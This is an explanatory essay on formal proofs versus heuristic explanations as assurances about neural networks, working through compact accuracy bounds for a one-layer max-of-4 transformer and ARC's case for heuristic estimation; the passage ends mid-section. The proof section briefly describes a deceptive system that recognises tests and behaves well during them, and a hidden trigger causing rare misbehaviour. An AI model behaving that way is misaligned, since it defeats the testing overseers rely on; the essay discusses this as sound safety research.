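# Heuristic explanations and formal proofs as assurances about neural networks

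## What it means to guarantee a property of a neural network

Formal proofs and heuristic explanations are two ways to work out how a neural network behaves by reasoning from its weights, the numbers set during training. A formal proof gives a bound that must hold if the proof's assumptions are true, for instance that the network answers correctly on at least 95% of inputs. A heuristic explanation gives a best estimate based on the structure that people or programs have found in the network so far, and the estimate can change when they find more. Both differ from ordinary testing, in which people run the network on some examples and extrapolate. Both also rely on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithm that a trained network carries out.

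People want stronger assurance than testing provides because the failures that matter most may be rare, or may occur on inputs that nobody thought to try. They disagree about how much stronger that assurance can realistically be. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, funded a detailed study of the formal-proof approach and is developing heuristic explanations itself. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that provable guarantees will not work for large networks in the long run because the notion of proof is too strict.

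### Properties as averages

Once training is over, a network is a fixed function. Its weights sit in a file, and anyone who has the file can compute the output for any input they like. What nobody knows, for a network of any size, is how the function behaves across all the inputs it might receive. A property is a stated fact about that behaviour, and usually it comes down to one number. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as an average score:

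s̄ = E[ f(l, M(t)) ]

M is the network, t an input, l the right answer for that input, and f a rule that scores the network's output against the right answer. E is the average over inputs, weighted by their probability under a stated distribution. If f gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s̄ is the accuracy. The network that Gross and colleagues study takes four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. They weight every sequence equally, so the accuracy is the fraction of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences that the network gets right.

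Changing the score or the input distribution changes the property. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) studied a similar network that takes ten numbers instead of four. He allowed no repeated numbers within an input, and his score was the probability the network assigned to the right answer, which he calls soft accuracy. His figures therefore measure a different property from those of Gross and colleagues.

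The score can also indicate harm. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a scheme in which a second program, a "catastrophe detector", outputs 1 when the network's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The average of this score over the chosen distribution is the probability of a catastrophe.

All of this holds only for the chosen distribution, so the number no longer applies if the inputs in real use are distributed differently. Gross and colleagues suggest choosing a distribution broad enough to cover any inputs that might occur. Their proofs also split the inputs into groups and bound the score on each, so one can reweight the groups for a different mix of inputs, although the resulting bound may be poor if the new mix is far from the old one.

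### Averages and worst cases

A network can have high average accuracy and still be wrong on some inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks on the four-number task, and their accuracy over all 16.8 million inputs averaged 99.92%. A network with exactly that accuracy gets about 13,400 inputs wrong, so it is right at least 99.9% of the time but not always.

The second statement is a worst-case property. It has the form "for every input x in some region, the output satisfies some condition", and a single exception refutes it. Most formal verification of neural networks has targeted such properties. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a test checks only one input, but in aircraft or medical software we want to know about all of them. The most widely studied case is local robustness,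 where an image classifier must give the same, correct label to every image within a small distance ε of a given image.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between verification tools. One typical problem consists of a network that reads handwritten digits, one image, a value of ε and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for either proving that the label never changes within ε of the image or finding an image within ε where it does, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. When tools disagree, the one that reported a violation has to support its answer with a counterexample, since a counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it.

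A worst-case property can be relaxed into an average. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) uses the violation rate, which is the share of an input region where the network fails. Full robustness allows no failing points, while the relaxed version only requires the violation rate to be small. The reason for relaxing the property is to reduce computation, since verifying full robustness is NP-complete and so no known method is fast on every instance.

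The dispute between proofs and heuristic explanations is mostly about averages over a whole distribution, such as accuracy or the chance of a harmful output. This is easy to forget because a proof about an average usually uses worst-case reasoning for the parts of the network that its author could not explain.

### Four ways to get the number

Running a network on every possible input and counting the correct answers gives its exact accuracy. Gross and colleagues chose sequences of four numbers because that was the longest length for which they could do this. Each further number multiplies the work by at least 64, and with twenty numbers there are about 10³⁶ sequences. An exact count can be wrong only if the code or the machine running it is faulty.

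Researchers can run the network on a random sample of inputs and average the scores. This goes wrong when the sample happens to be unrepresentative.

A formal proof can establish a lower bound on a network's accuracy, a number that the true accuracy does not fall below. If the proof is correct, the bound can fail only if one of the proof's assumptions is false. This can happen in practice. For example, the compact proofs of Gross and colleagues treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but real computers round. Gross and colleagues leave this gap to future work and expect that existing techniques can close it. A bound can also be true but useless, since "at least 0%" is a valid lower bound on any accuracy.

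Researchers can also deduce an estimate from the weights without claiming to have proved it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (a different Wu), do this for simple networks with random weights. They pass an approximate description of the input distribution through the network layer by layer, without running any individual input. Such a mechanistic estimate goes wrong when the network contains structure that its underlying explanation misses.

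ARC uses an example to show how deducing an estimate differs from sampling. Suppose a network takes a string of n bits as input, and the only available explanation suggests that its average output is 0. It then outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. A sampler estimates an average of 1, assuming the hundred inputs are typical. A purely mechanistic estimator gives 100/2ⁿ, which is practically zero, because it counts the hundred outputs it has checked but has no structural reason to expect the others to be similar. Most people would reasonably trust the sampler's estimate more. ARC responds that if the network really does always output 1, there should be a short explanation of why. Sampling can detect that a reason exists without finding it, but the mechanistic estimator needs the explanation before it can give the right number.

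Sampling is the method that both alternatives have to beat. It estimates an average score by drawing N inputs independently, scoring each one and averaging the results. If the scores have variance σ², the expected squared error of the estimate is σ²/N. The typical error is therefore σ/√N, so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many samples. ARC and Wu and colleagues express the same relationship as the number of samples needed, which is about 1/ε² for a squared error of order ε². The formula does not depend on the number of possible inputs, so sampling works equally well on 16.8 million inputs and on 10³⁶, which is a large part of why it is so hard to beat.

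For accuracy, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the true accuracy. For a network with p = 99.92%, a test on 10,000 random sequences has a typical error of about 0.03 percentage points. That is an excellent measurement of accuracy but a rather poor one of the failure rate, which is only 0.08%. The tester should expect eight failures, give or take three.

When failures are rarer still, the tester may see none. This does not mean there are none to see. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, a calculation set out for side effects in small medical trials in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*:

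p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is nearly −3. So 10,000 runs without a failure still allow a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, and lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million runs without a failure. For the four-number task, three million is almost a fifth of all possible inputs.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies an exact limit of this kind to language models on school mathematics problems. When a model made no mistakes on a million samples, the reported upper limit on its failure rate was 5.3 in a million. This is higher than the 3 in a million given by the 3/N rule because it uses a confidence level above 95%.

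### The max-of-K model

Researchers working on heuristic explanations and on formal proofs have both studied the same kind of toy network, the max-of-K model, so it is useful for comparing the two approaches. The model outputs the largest of K input numbers. It uses the transformer design behind current chatbots, but has only one layer, with a single attention head and no MLP layers (the blocks of artificial neurons that ordinary transformers place between their attention layers). In the main version, K is 4, the numbers run from 0 to 63, and the model's internal vectors have 32 entries, its width. Gross and colleagues trained their 151 copies from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, or less than 2.5% of the possible ones.

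The model stores a vector of 32 values, called an embedding, for each of the 64 possible numbers, and another 32-value vector for each of the four positions in the sequence. The computation starts by looking up the embedding of each input number and adding the vector for its position, which produces four vectors, one for each input number.

The attention head then moves information between positions. Only the output at the last position counts, so we need to follow only that position. The head computes a score for each of the four positions, including the last. It then applies softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, to get four positive weights that add up to 1. It averages the four vectors using these weights, transforms the result and adds it to the vector already at the last position. A final matrix converts the sum into 64 scores called logits,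 one for each possible answer, and the model outputs the answer with the highest logit.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed how to take a model like this apart. Apart from the softmax, every step is a multiplication by a matrix or an addition, so one can multiply the matrices together in advance and get tables that run directly from input numbers to effects. Leaving out some small terms that depend on position, the whole max-of-4 model is

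logits = a₁·OV(t₁) + a₂·OV(t₂) + a₃·OV(t₃) + a₄·OV(t₄) + D(t₄)

where t₁ to t₄ are the input numbers and a₁ to a₄ the attention weights. The weights come from the QK circuit (for "query" and "key"), a 64-by-64 table that gives the attention score for each pairing of the last number with a number in the sequence. The OV circuit ("output" and "value") is another 64-by-64 table, and its row for a given number lists what attention to that number adds to each of the 64 logits. D is the direct path, the contribution that the last number makes by skipping the attention head altogether. The split is useful because the parts separate cleanly: once the attention weights are fixed, everything else is a plain sum.

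The trained model attends far more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. In the QK table, the score hardly depends on the last number. It depends on the number receiving the attention, and rises by about 1.24 each time that number increases by one. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so each number gets roughly 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. In the OV table, the largest entry in nearly every number's row is the one for the number itself, which exceeds the average of the others by about 22. Attention to 40 therefore raises the logit for 40.

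On the input 12, 40, 39, 7, these average figures give 40 about 77% of the attention and 39 nearly all the rest, and the logit for 40 beats the logit for 39 by around 12. The input 39, 40, 39, 39 is harder. The three 39s together get 47% of the attention and the 40 gets 53%, so the lead shrinks to about 1.5. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the model is vulnerable to near-ties like this one. Entries in the direct path have a typical size of 2.5, so the parts that the simple explanation ignores are large enough to matter here.

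The copying also breaks down for numbers below about 7, where the largest entry in a number's OV row is not reliably the one for that number. This reduces accuracy only slightly, because only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6.

Gross and colleagues worked out this account by studying one of their models closely, then checked it on all 151 models. The pattern "larger numbers get higher scores" accounts for almost everything in the QK table. Measured by singular values, it is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. To test whether the order of the numbers mattered, they also deleted the part of the attention scores that depends on position, and average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

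## The case for proof

Gross and colleagues reverse-engineered the max-of-4 model to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. Sampling already measures the accuracy of such a small model very precisely, and an exact count is also possible. But people thinking about much more capable systems want proofs because they expect testing to fail on those systems.

### What advocates want from a proof

Testers can find failures, but they cannot show that none are left. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got round within a day of release despite months of detailed evaluation. The paper compares this with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. After engineers developed a better theory of structures, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade.

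Testing is even weaker against a deceptive system, which might detect features that appear only in tests and behave well when it does. Its results would then look the same as a safe system's, however many tests people ran. A proof avoids this problem because it does not depend on observing the system's behavior. It starts from a description of the system, such as a network's weights, and its conclusion holds for every input the theorem covers, including those nobody tested.

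How much a proof helps depends on the theorem. Suppose a hidden trigger makes a network misbehave on one input in a billion. A proof that the network never misbehaves would rule out the trigger, but a proof that it behaves well on at least 95% of inputs would not, because the trigger is too rare to affect that bound.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, add that people can accept a proof from a source they do not trust, because no AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement. Finding a proof means searching an enormous space of possible strings, but checking one is quick and mechanical. The checker for Metamath, a language for writing formal proofs, is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. An AI could therefore write both a program and the proof that the program is safe, as long as the AI did not write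 the checker. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point and conclude that humans need to understand only the checker, not the system or the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues define guaranteed safe AI through three components. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee does not have to be a proof that nothing can go wrong. They grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing, from ad hoc trials to automated searches that look at the system's internal states. At levels 6 and 7, the testing would eventually cover every input if it ran forever, and at level 8 the tester also knows how much is still uncovered. Level 9 requires a sound upper bound on the probability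 of failure, and a proof that failure is impossible also qualifies. Level 10 also requires that humans can read and check the proof.

They want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees, but their definition also allows an estimate of an upper bound, provided that the estimate converges as the computation continues. Such an estimate may be wrong when somebody relies on it, so even this programme leaves some room for assurances that are not proofs.

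Much of the programme also doesn't involve proving things about a trained network. In Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, the verifier can check each output against the world model while the network stays a black box. They suspect that a separate route, proving things about the network's own policy, may be harder, because the rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a policy that plays chess well. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems people eventually deploy with proofs will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. In their plan, a neural network learns first, and an AI then translates what the network has learned into ordinary code that comes with a proof.

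Gross pursued formal proof, the route that these advocates thought less promising. He came to it from software verification. *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (Filan, 2025) introduces him as a member of the team that verified the encryption code used for HTTPS, the protocol behind secure web pages. In his talk *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross argues that if human-level AI arrived tomorrow, people would need formal proof to trust an automated pipeline for explaining networks.

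Most ways of scoring an explanation measure only how faithful it is to the network. By that standard, a complete record of running the network on every input is a perfect explanation, but nobody learns anything from it. Gross worries that a pipeline optimised for faithfulness alone could produce such explanations. He proposes to score explanations by the proofs they make possible, so an explanation scores higher if it allows a shorter proof of the same bound, or a better bound from a proof of the same length. In their slides, *Compact Proofs*, Gibson, Gross and colleagues (2024) say such a score is useful in practice because people can optimise whatever they can measure.

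Tegmark and Omohundro argue from a theorem of Gödel's that if a safety property has no proof, then some way to violate it must exist, and a capable enough adversary may find it. For a network with finitely many inputs, every true property has a proof, since one can check it on every input. But that proof may be far too long for anyone to carry out, which is another reason length matters. Gross and colleagues estimate that checking every input to a max-of-20 model would take about 2¹⁴⁸ arithmetic operations, or roughly 2⁷⁰ times the compute used to train GPT-3. They needed to know whether understanding a network can make the proof short enough to use.

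### A theorem about one set of weights

The theorems in the study all have the form

E[ f(l, M(t)) ] ≥ b

where the left side is the average score of the model M, here its accuracy over all sequences of four numbers, and b is the lower bound. The proof of such a theorem has two parts. One is a program C, which takes a model's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument Q, which shows that for any model M′ of this design, whatever its weights, C(M′) is no higher than the model's true accuracy. To get a bound for a particular model, one runs C on its weights and sets b = C(M). The complete proof is Q together with a record of every step in that run.

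Q needs proving only once, and C can then be run on each of the 151 models. Q is also short compared with the weights, and even shorter compared with the record of a computation on them. Gross and colleagues therefore define the length of the proof as the amount of computation needed to run C. They measure this in arithmetic operations, and also by how fast it grows as the model and its inputs get larger. They measure tightness as b divided by the true accuracy.

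This falls somewhat short of having a 300-line program check everything. The paper presents Q as ordinary written mathematics, and it only sketches some of the theorems for the proofs that need the least computation. A mistake there would undermine every bound that depends on it. Translating Q into a language that a proof checker can read would remove this weakness, and the method allows this.

The proofs must also account for the parts of the model that nobody has explained. Interpretability researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the parts it treats as unimportant with something neutral, such as zeros or averages, and checking whether the model still works. Gross and colleagues describe a proof as a pessimal ablation, which replaces those parts with whichever values would hurt the model most. If the model's answer is still right with those values, it is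 also right with the real ones, which cannot be worse.

The direct path, for example, carries the last number's own contribution to the logits. A careful calculation would look up that contribution for each possible last number. A faster one finds the most harmful contribution that any last number could make and assumes it every time. The program then checks combinations that no real sequence produces, such as the attention pattern for one last number with the direct path of another. The shortcut saves a lot of computation, but when an impossible combination fails, the real sequences grouped with it can't be counted as correct either, which lowers the bound.

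### From every sequence to every triple

The brute-force proof uses no understanding of how the model works. C runs the model on every sequence, so b equals the true accuracy. This takes about 2⁴⁷ operations.

The next proof uses the fact that the attention head takes a weighted average, which always lies between the smallest and largest values being averaged, so it may be enough to check only the extremes. The proof has to consider only the weights that softmax can actually produce. If it allowed every possible weighting, the bound would be 0%, because the worst one puts no weight on the largest number.

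Gross and colleagues do this with what they call pure sequences, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last, and optionally one other that is smaller than the largest. For example, the input 12, 40, 39, 7 is not pure because it has four distinct numbers. But if the model is right on the pure sequences 12, 40, 12, 7 and 39, 40, 39, 7, whatever the order of their first three numbers, it must also be right on the original input.

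The reason is easiest to see if we ignore position. Suppose the danger is that the model answers 39 instead of 40. Let v be the amount by which attention to a given number favours 39 over 40, and let w be the exponential of its attention score. The attention head's total push towards 39 is the sum of w·v over the four positions, divided by the sum of w. Write A and B for the parts of those two sums that come from the 40 and the 7, which stay the same throughout. The push is then

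- for 12, 40, 12, 7: (A + 2w₁₂v₁₂) / (B + 2w₁₂)
- for 39, 40, 39, 7: (A + 2w₃₉v₃₉) / (B + 2w₃₉)
- for 12, 40, 39, 7: (A + w₁₂v₁₂ + w₃₉v₃₉) / (B + w₁₂ + w₃₉)

The third fraction is the result of halving the numerators and denominators of the first two, then adding the numerators together and the denominators together. When the denominators are positive, a fraction formed this way always lies between the original two. The mixed sequence therefore always does at least as well as the worse of the two pure ones. With the average figures for these models, the logit for 40 exceeds the logit for 39 by about 22 on the first sequence, 6 on the second and 12 on the third. The same argument works for any other wrong answer, and the direct path does not affect it because the last number is the same in all three sequences.

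C uses this to count sequences in bulk. It goes through every choice of largest number, last number, and how many of the other positions hold something smaller than the largest. For each choice, it tries every possible third number and keeps those for which the pure sequence passes. Suppose the largest number is 40, the last is 7, two other positions hold smaller numbers, and 30 third numbers pass. There are 3 ways to choose the two positions and 30² ways to fill them, so C counts 2,700 sequences as correct. It counts a sequence as wrong if it cannot certify it. Position has a small effect on the real model, so C assumes the least favourable order.

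Each case involves three numbers, so the number of operations grows with the cube of the range of numbers. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof. It needs about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than brute force, partly because C can look up most quantities in tables computed once. The bound averages 0.9531.

The shortfall of 4.6 percentage points corresponds to about 770,000 sequences that a typical model gets right but the proof fails to certify. Near-ties can cause this. If the pure sequence 39, 40, 39, 39 fails under C's worst-case assumption about position, C removes 39 from the list for that case. The sequence 12, 40, 39, 39 then goes uncounted too, although the model probably gets it right by a comfortable margin.

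As advocates hope, the cubic proof also works when there are too many possible inputs to test them all. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models on longer sequences or a wider range of numbers. In under two minutes, the proof certified an average accuracy of 94.1% with five numbers, 91.4% with ten and 88.4% with twenty. With twenty numbers, it left 11.6% of inputs uncertified, although the true accuracy, estimated by sampling, was about 99.5%.

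### Cheaper proofs

When the range of numbers doubles, a cubic proof takes eight times as much computation. To do better, C has to avoid going through all the triples, which requires the full account of how the model works.

C avoids some computation because attention rises with the size of a number. In the model that the researchers studied most closely, a number just below the largest can raise a wrong logit by around 13, a number three below by about 1.1, and a number four below by about 0.3. So if all the smaller numbers are some distance below the largest, it hardly matters which ones they are, and C can assume the worst case without losing much. C does not try to cover sequences where the gap is too small, which are about 6.9% of sequences in this model.

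The researchers have to find a gap that works for each case, and the obvious way to find one takes longer than brute force. But that search is not part of the proof, which only has to list the gaps and verify that they work. This is a small example of the asymmetry Tegmark and Omohundro rely on, that checking an answer can be easier than finding it.

The mean+diff trick is another way to save computation, and it applies to sums. Suppose C must compute a lower bound on f(x, y) + g(y, z) over all values of x, y and z, but trying every triple would take too long. The naive approach is to minimise f and g separately and add the results. This bound can be far too low, because the two minima may occur at different values of y. For example, if f = y and g = −y, with y between 0 and 10, the sum is always 0 but the naive bound is −10.

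The remedy is to replace f by its average over x, written f̄(y), and treat the difference separately:

min [f(x, y) + g(y, z)] ≥ min [f̄(y) + g(y, z)] + min [f(x, y) − f̄(y)]

On the right, the first minimum is over y and z and the second is over x and y, so C only goes through pairs. In the example, the bound is now 0, which is exact. The inequality holds for any f and g, but it is only useful if f hardly depends on x. Researchers need to understand the model to know which quantities have this property. In the max-of-4 model, the attention scores hardly depend on the last number, so averaging over it loses little. This trick raises the average bound of the basic sub-cubic proof from 0.349 to 0.702, with about the same number of operations.

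The last kind of saving is low-rank approximation. One pattern, higher scores for larger numbers, dominates the QK table, so the table is nearly the product of one column of 64 numbers and one row of 64 numbers. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, finds the best such product and gives singular values that measure the strength of each pattern in the table. C then works with the main pattern exactly and needs only a limit on the remainder.

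That limit has to be quick to compute, and a good one was hard to get because worst-case errors compound when several matrices are multiplied. To bound how much two entries in a row of a matrix product AB can differ, Gross and colleagues multiply the absolute value of entry k in the same row of A by the largest difference between two entries in row k of B, then sum over k. C can calculate this without multiplying the matrices. When they relied on singular values alone, the bound for one low-rank proof fell from 0.675 to 0.284. The bound for another, which approximates the direct path, fell from 0.633 to 0.0000034. This is about 57 certified sequences out of 16.8 million, fewer than the 64 sequences in which all four numbers are the same.

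The table gives the main results of Gross and colleagues, averaged over the 151 models. Here v is the range of numbers (64), k the length of the sequence (4) and d the width of the model (32). "Unexplained dimensions" is their measure of how much of the model a proof treats as a black box.

| Proof | How the cost grows | Operations | Unexplained dimensions | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | vᵏ⁺¹kd | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ | 0.9992 |
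| Cubic | v³k² | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | v²k² + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.349 |
| Low-rank QK | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 2¹² | 0.675 |
| Low-rank QK, singular values only | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2²² | 2¹² | 0.284 |
| Low-rank direct path | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.633 |
| Low-rank direct path, singular values only | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹³ | 0.0000034 |
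| Fastest-growing QK terms removed | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2²¹ | 2¹² | 0.316 |

For max-of-4, the sub-cubic proofs are a poor trade-off. They use about a sixteenth of the operations of the cubic proof, which already took little computation, and their bound is 25 percentage points lower. The reduction in computation grows with the size of the problem, however. With ten numbers drawn from a range of 128, the cubic proof takes 2³¹ operations and certifies 88.2%. The sub-cubic proof takes 2²⁴ operations, a factor of 128 fewer, and certifies 62.2%, which is a similar loss.

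None of the proofs eliminated the v²d term. It comes from the OV circuit, the table that copies the number receiving attention to the output. The researchers found no way to bound this table with less computation than multiplying it out in full.

### What proof length has to do with understanding

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof, and 100 sub-cubic variants that combine the tricks in different ways. They draw two main conclusions from the comparison.

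"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" argues that shorter proofs both need and provide more understanding. Its evidence is the count of unexplained dimensions, the number of values one would still have to fill in if the proof's assumptions about the model's structure were correct. A brute-force proof makes no such assumptions, so it needs 64 logits for each of 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof assumes that the model splits into the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path, which leaves about 2¹⁴ table entries. Sub-cubic proofs reduce the count to 2¹³ or 2¹².

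The general direction is clear, but the evidence is weaker than the total of 102 strategies might suggest. The 100 sub-cubic variants have similar values on both measures, so the trend depends mostly on the contrast between three families of proof. The researchers call the correlation suggestive.

The claim that proofs provide understanding rests on examples. When the researchers replaced every row of the direct-path table with the average row, the bound hardly changed, which showed that the direct path barely depends on the last number. They also learned from failing to shorten the OV part. The model copies 64 different numbers through vectors with only 32 entries, and they do not fully understand how. These gains are modest, and the researchers acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the model.

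Their other conclusion is that a more faithful interpretation gives a tighter bound at the same proof length. To test it, they took proofs that approximate the QK table by its single strongest pattern, and compared models in which this approximation was more or less accurate. Their measure of accuracy was the ratio between the table's largest and second-largest singular values. The trend was clearest for the strategy that uses singular values alone to limit the error. Across the 151 models, the best-fitting line was

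b / s̄ = 0.00020 × (ratio) + 0.44

where s̄ is the true accuracy. R² was 0.41, meaning that the ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness. This is a better test than the count of dimensions, because the strategy stays fixed and only the model changes. The effect is fairly small, though. The ratio averages 620 with a standard deviation of 130, so a model one standard deviation above average gains less than 3 percentage points. On the longer or wider tasks, R² ranged from 0.22 to 0.42.

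The two conclusions seem to conflict, because when all the strategies are compared together, more understanding goes with worse bounds. Brute force, for example, uses no understanding and gives an exact bound. Gross and colleagues explain this as a case of Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group reverses when the groups are combined. A shorter proof compresses the model more, and this loses information unless the model really is as simple as the compressed version. Better understanding reduces the loss at a given proof length, but would eliminate it only if the explanation left nothing out.

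### What a proof takes for granted

The usual objection to relying on proofs is that a proof is only as good as its assumptions. This problem is easy to miss in the max-of-4 study, because "output the largest number" is about as clear as a specification can be, whereas nobody can specify "do no harm" that clearly. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on complicated facts about the world, and that people disagree about borderline cases. One can substitute something easier to measure, but even a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

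They mainly reply that most other approaches have the same problem, since those also need some formal statement of what the system should do. They add that regulators and the public can inspect a written specification and argue about it. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Verifying such requirements would clearly be worthwhile, but they mostly apply to the software and machines around an AI system and do little to constrain how a trained network behaves.

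The reply that everyone needs a specification is only partly convincing. A tester can ask human judges whether outputs are harmful without anyone defining harm, but a proof needs a scoring rule defined in mathematical terms. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications in which a neural network stands in for a human concept. The proof then guarantees only that the system avoids whatever this second network classifies as harm, and someone still has to establish that its classifications are right.

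Proofs about effects in the real world also depend on a model of the world. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone can prove a real general AI safe. He argues that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories, and that a design simple enough to prove things about would probably need too much computing power to be feasible.

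Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the guarantee can take the uncertainty into account. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification whenever the model is right, then it meets the specification over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This bound falls as n grows, and if ε is one in a million, it is about 37% after a million steps. They recommend watching for signs that the world model is failing, keeping a trustworthy backup system ready, and reverifying the system at intervals so that each guarantee covers only a limited period.

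They also argue that any AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably must be operating in a world that someone can model accurately enough. This seems right, but it shows only that good enough models are possible. A verifier can't use a model in the weights of a dangerous AI unless people can extract and check it.

The compact proofs need no world model, because they concern only which outputs follow from which inputs, but they do need a distribution of inputs. Gross and colleagues bound the score group by group, so they can get a bound even for a distribution that an adversary chooses. That bound would be zero, however, because an adversary would choose the groups on which the proof certifies nothing. An average of 95% therefore gives little assurance against an attacker who picks the inputs, and protection against such an attacker requires a worst-case guarantee.

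Another problem is that the compact proofs ignore rounding error. Accounting for it would require proving two more limits: ε on how much rounding changes the output of C, and ε′ on how much it changes the model's accuracy. The bound for the model as it actually runs would then be b − ε − ε′. Gross and colleagues hope that existing methods will supply both limits, which is plausible for a model with one layer. Hardware can also fail in less orderly ways, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend the proofs to the hardware, but Goertzel's point about physics applies there.

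Advocates reply that every method makes such assumptions, and that a proof at least puts them in writing where others can challenge them. This is a strong reply for the choice of inputs, since a tester who samples from the wrong distribution is misled in the same way and may not notice. It is weaker for rounding, because a tester runs the real network on a real machine, and the results already include any rounding errors on the inputs tried.

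## The case for heuristic explanations

ARC objects to formal proof mainly because, even when all its assumptions hold, a proof must account for every way the parts of a network might affect one another, including ways that have nothing to do with why the network works. The direct path in the max-of-4 model is a small example.

In a proof, incidental effects like this become error terms, which are the differences between the network's real computation and the simplified account of it. The proof has to use the worst case for each one, as the compact proofs did. ARC proposes using a well-founded best guess instead.

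### Why it is hard to prove that a pattern is absent

A proof could avoid assuming the worst case if it showed that an error term has no harmful pattern, for instance that the errors favour wrong answers no more often than right ones. ARC argues that such statements are especially hard to prove, and gives several examples.

One example is the digits of π. Mathematicians suspect that π is normal in base ten, meaning that every block of digits turns up as often as it would in a random sequence, so that a tenth of the digits are 0s. According to Eurasia Review's *Pi*, all ten trillion possible thirteen-digit sequences occur within the first 294.4 trillion digits. We would expect this from random digits, but it doesn't prove that π is normal, because a pattern could begin later.

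Another is the Collatz conjecture, which is that repeatedly halving a positive whole number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, always leads to 1. If odd and even numbers come up like coin flips, each tripling goes with two halvings on average, so the numbers tend to shrink by about a quarter per round. But some starting number might produce a sequence of odd and even values that makes it grow forever. ProofAtlas, a website for machine-checked mathematics, describes a 2026 proof that at least some fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1, but the full conjecture remains open. Mathematicians have proved that natural generalisations of the problem are undecidable, so no single procedure can settle every case of them.

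Cryptographic hash functions are designed to have no usable pattern. SHA-256, for example, turns its input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. It is very hard to determine whether any 256-bit input produces all zeros, but it is easy to estimate the probability. If the output bits behave like fair coin flips, each input has a 2⁻²⁵⁶ chance of producing all zeros. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

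Proofs of this kind are sometimes possible. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that in November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth formula. The limit is about what one would expect if the primes were scattered at random, so the hypothesis is a very important statement about a lack of structure. The proof took 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

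This weakens any argument that rests on what human mathematicians can do. It helps the case for proofs about neural networks less, because there the question is whether a short proof exists. Each newly trained network also has its own weights and its own possible patterns to rule out, whereas the primes are always the same.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives an example from physics. It is fairly easy to predict how a gas spreads through a room by treating the molecules as moving independently. The same method would give completely wrong answers for a system in which complex life evolves, because life organises huge numbers of molecules. A proof that the method works would therefore have to show, among other things, that life is rare in the system. People who estimate how fast a room cools when someone opens a window don't first try to prove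 this, and it would be odd to distrust their estimate for that reason.

### Assuming there is no pattern until someone finds one

A heuristic explanation starts from the assumption that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. ARC notes that interpretability researchers already reason this way, citing work by Olah and colleagues on an image-recognition network. In that network, a neuron in an early layer and another in a later layer both respond to curves. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects them, and researchers can study it to see how the later neuron builds on the earlier one.

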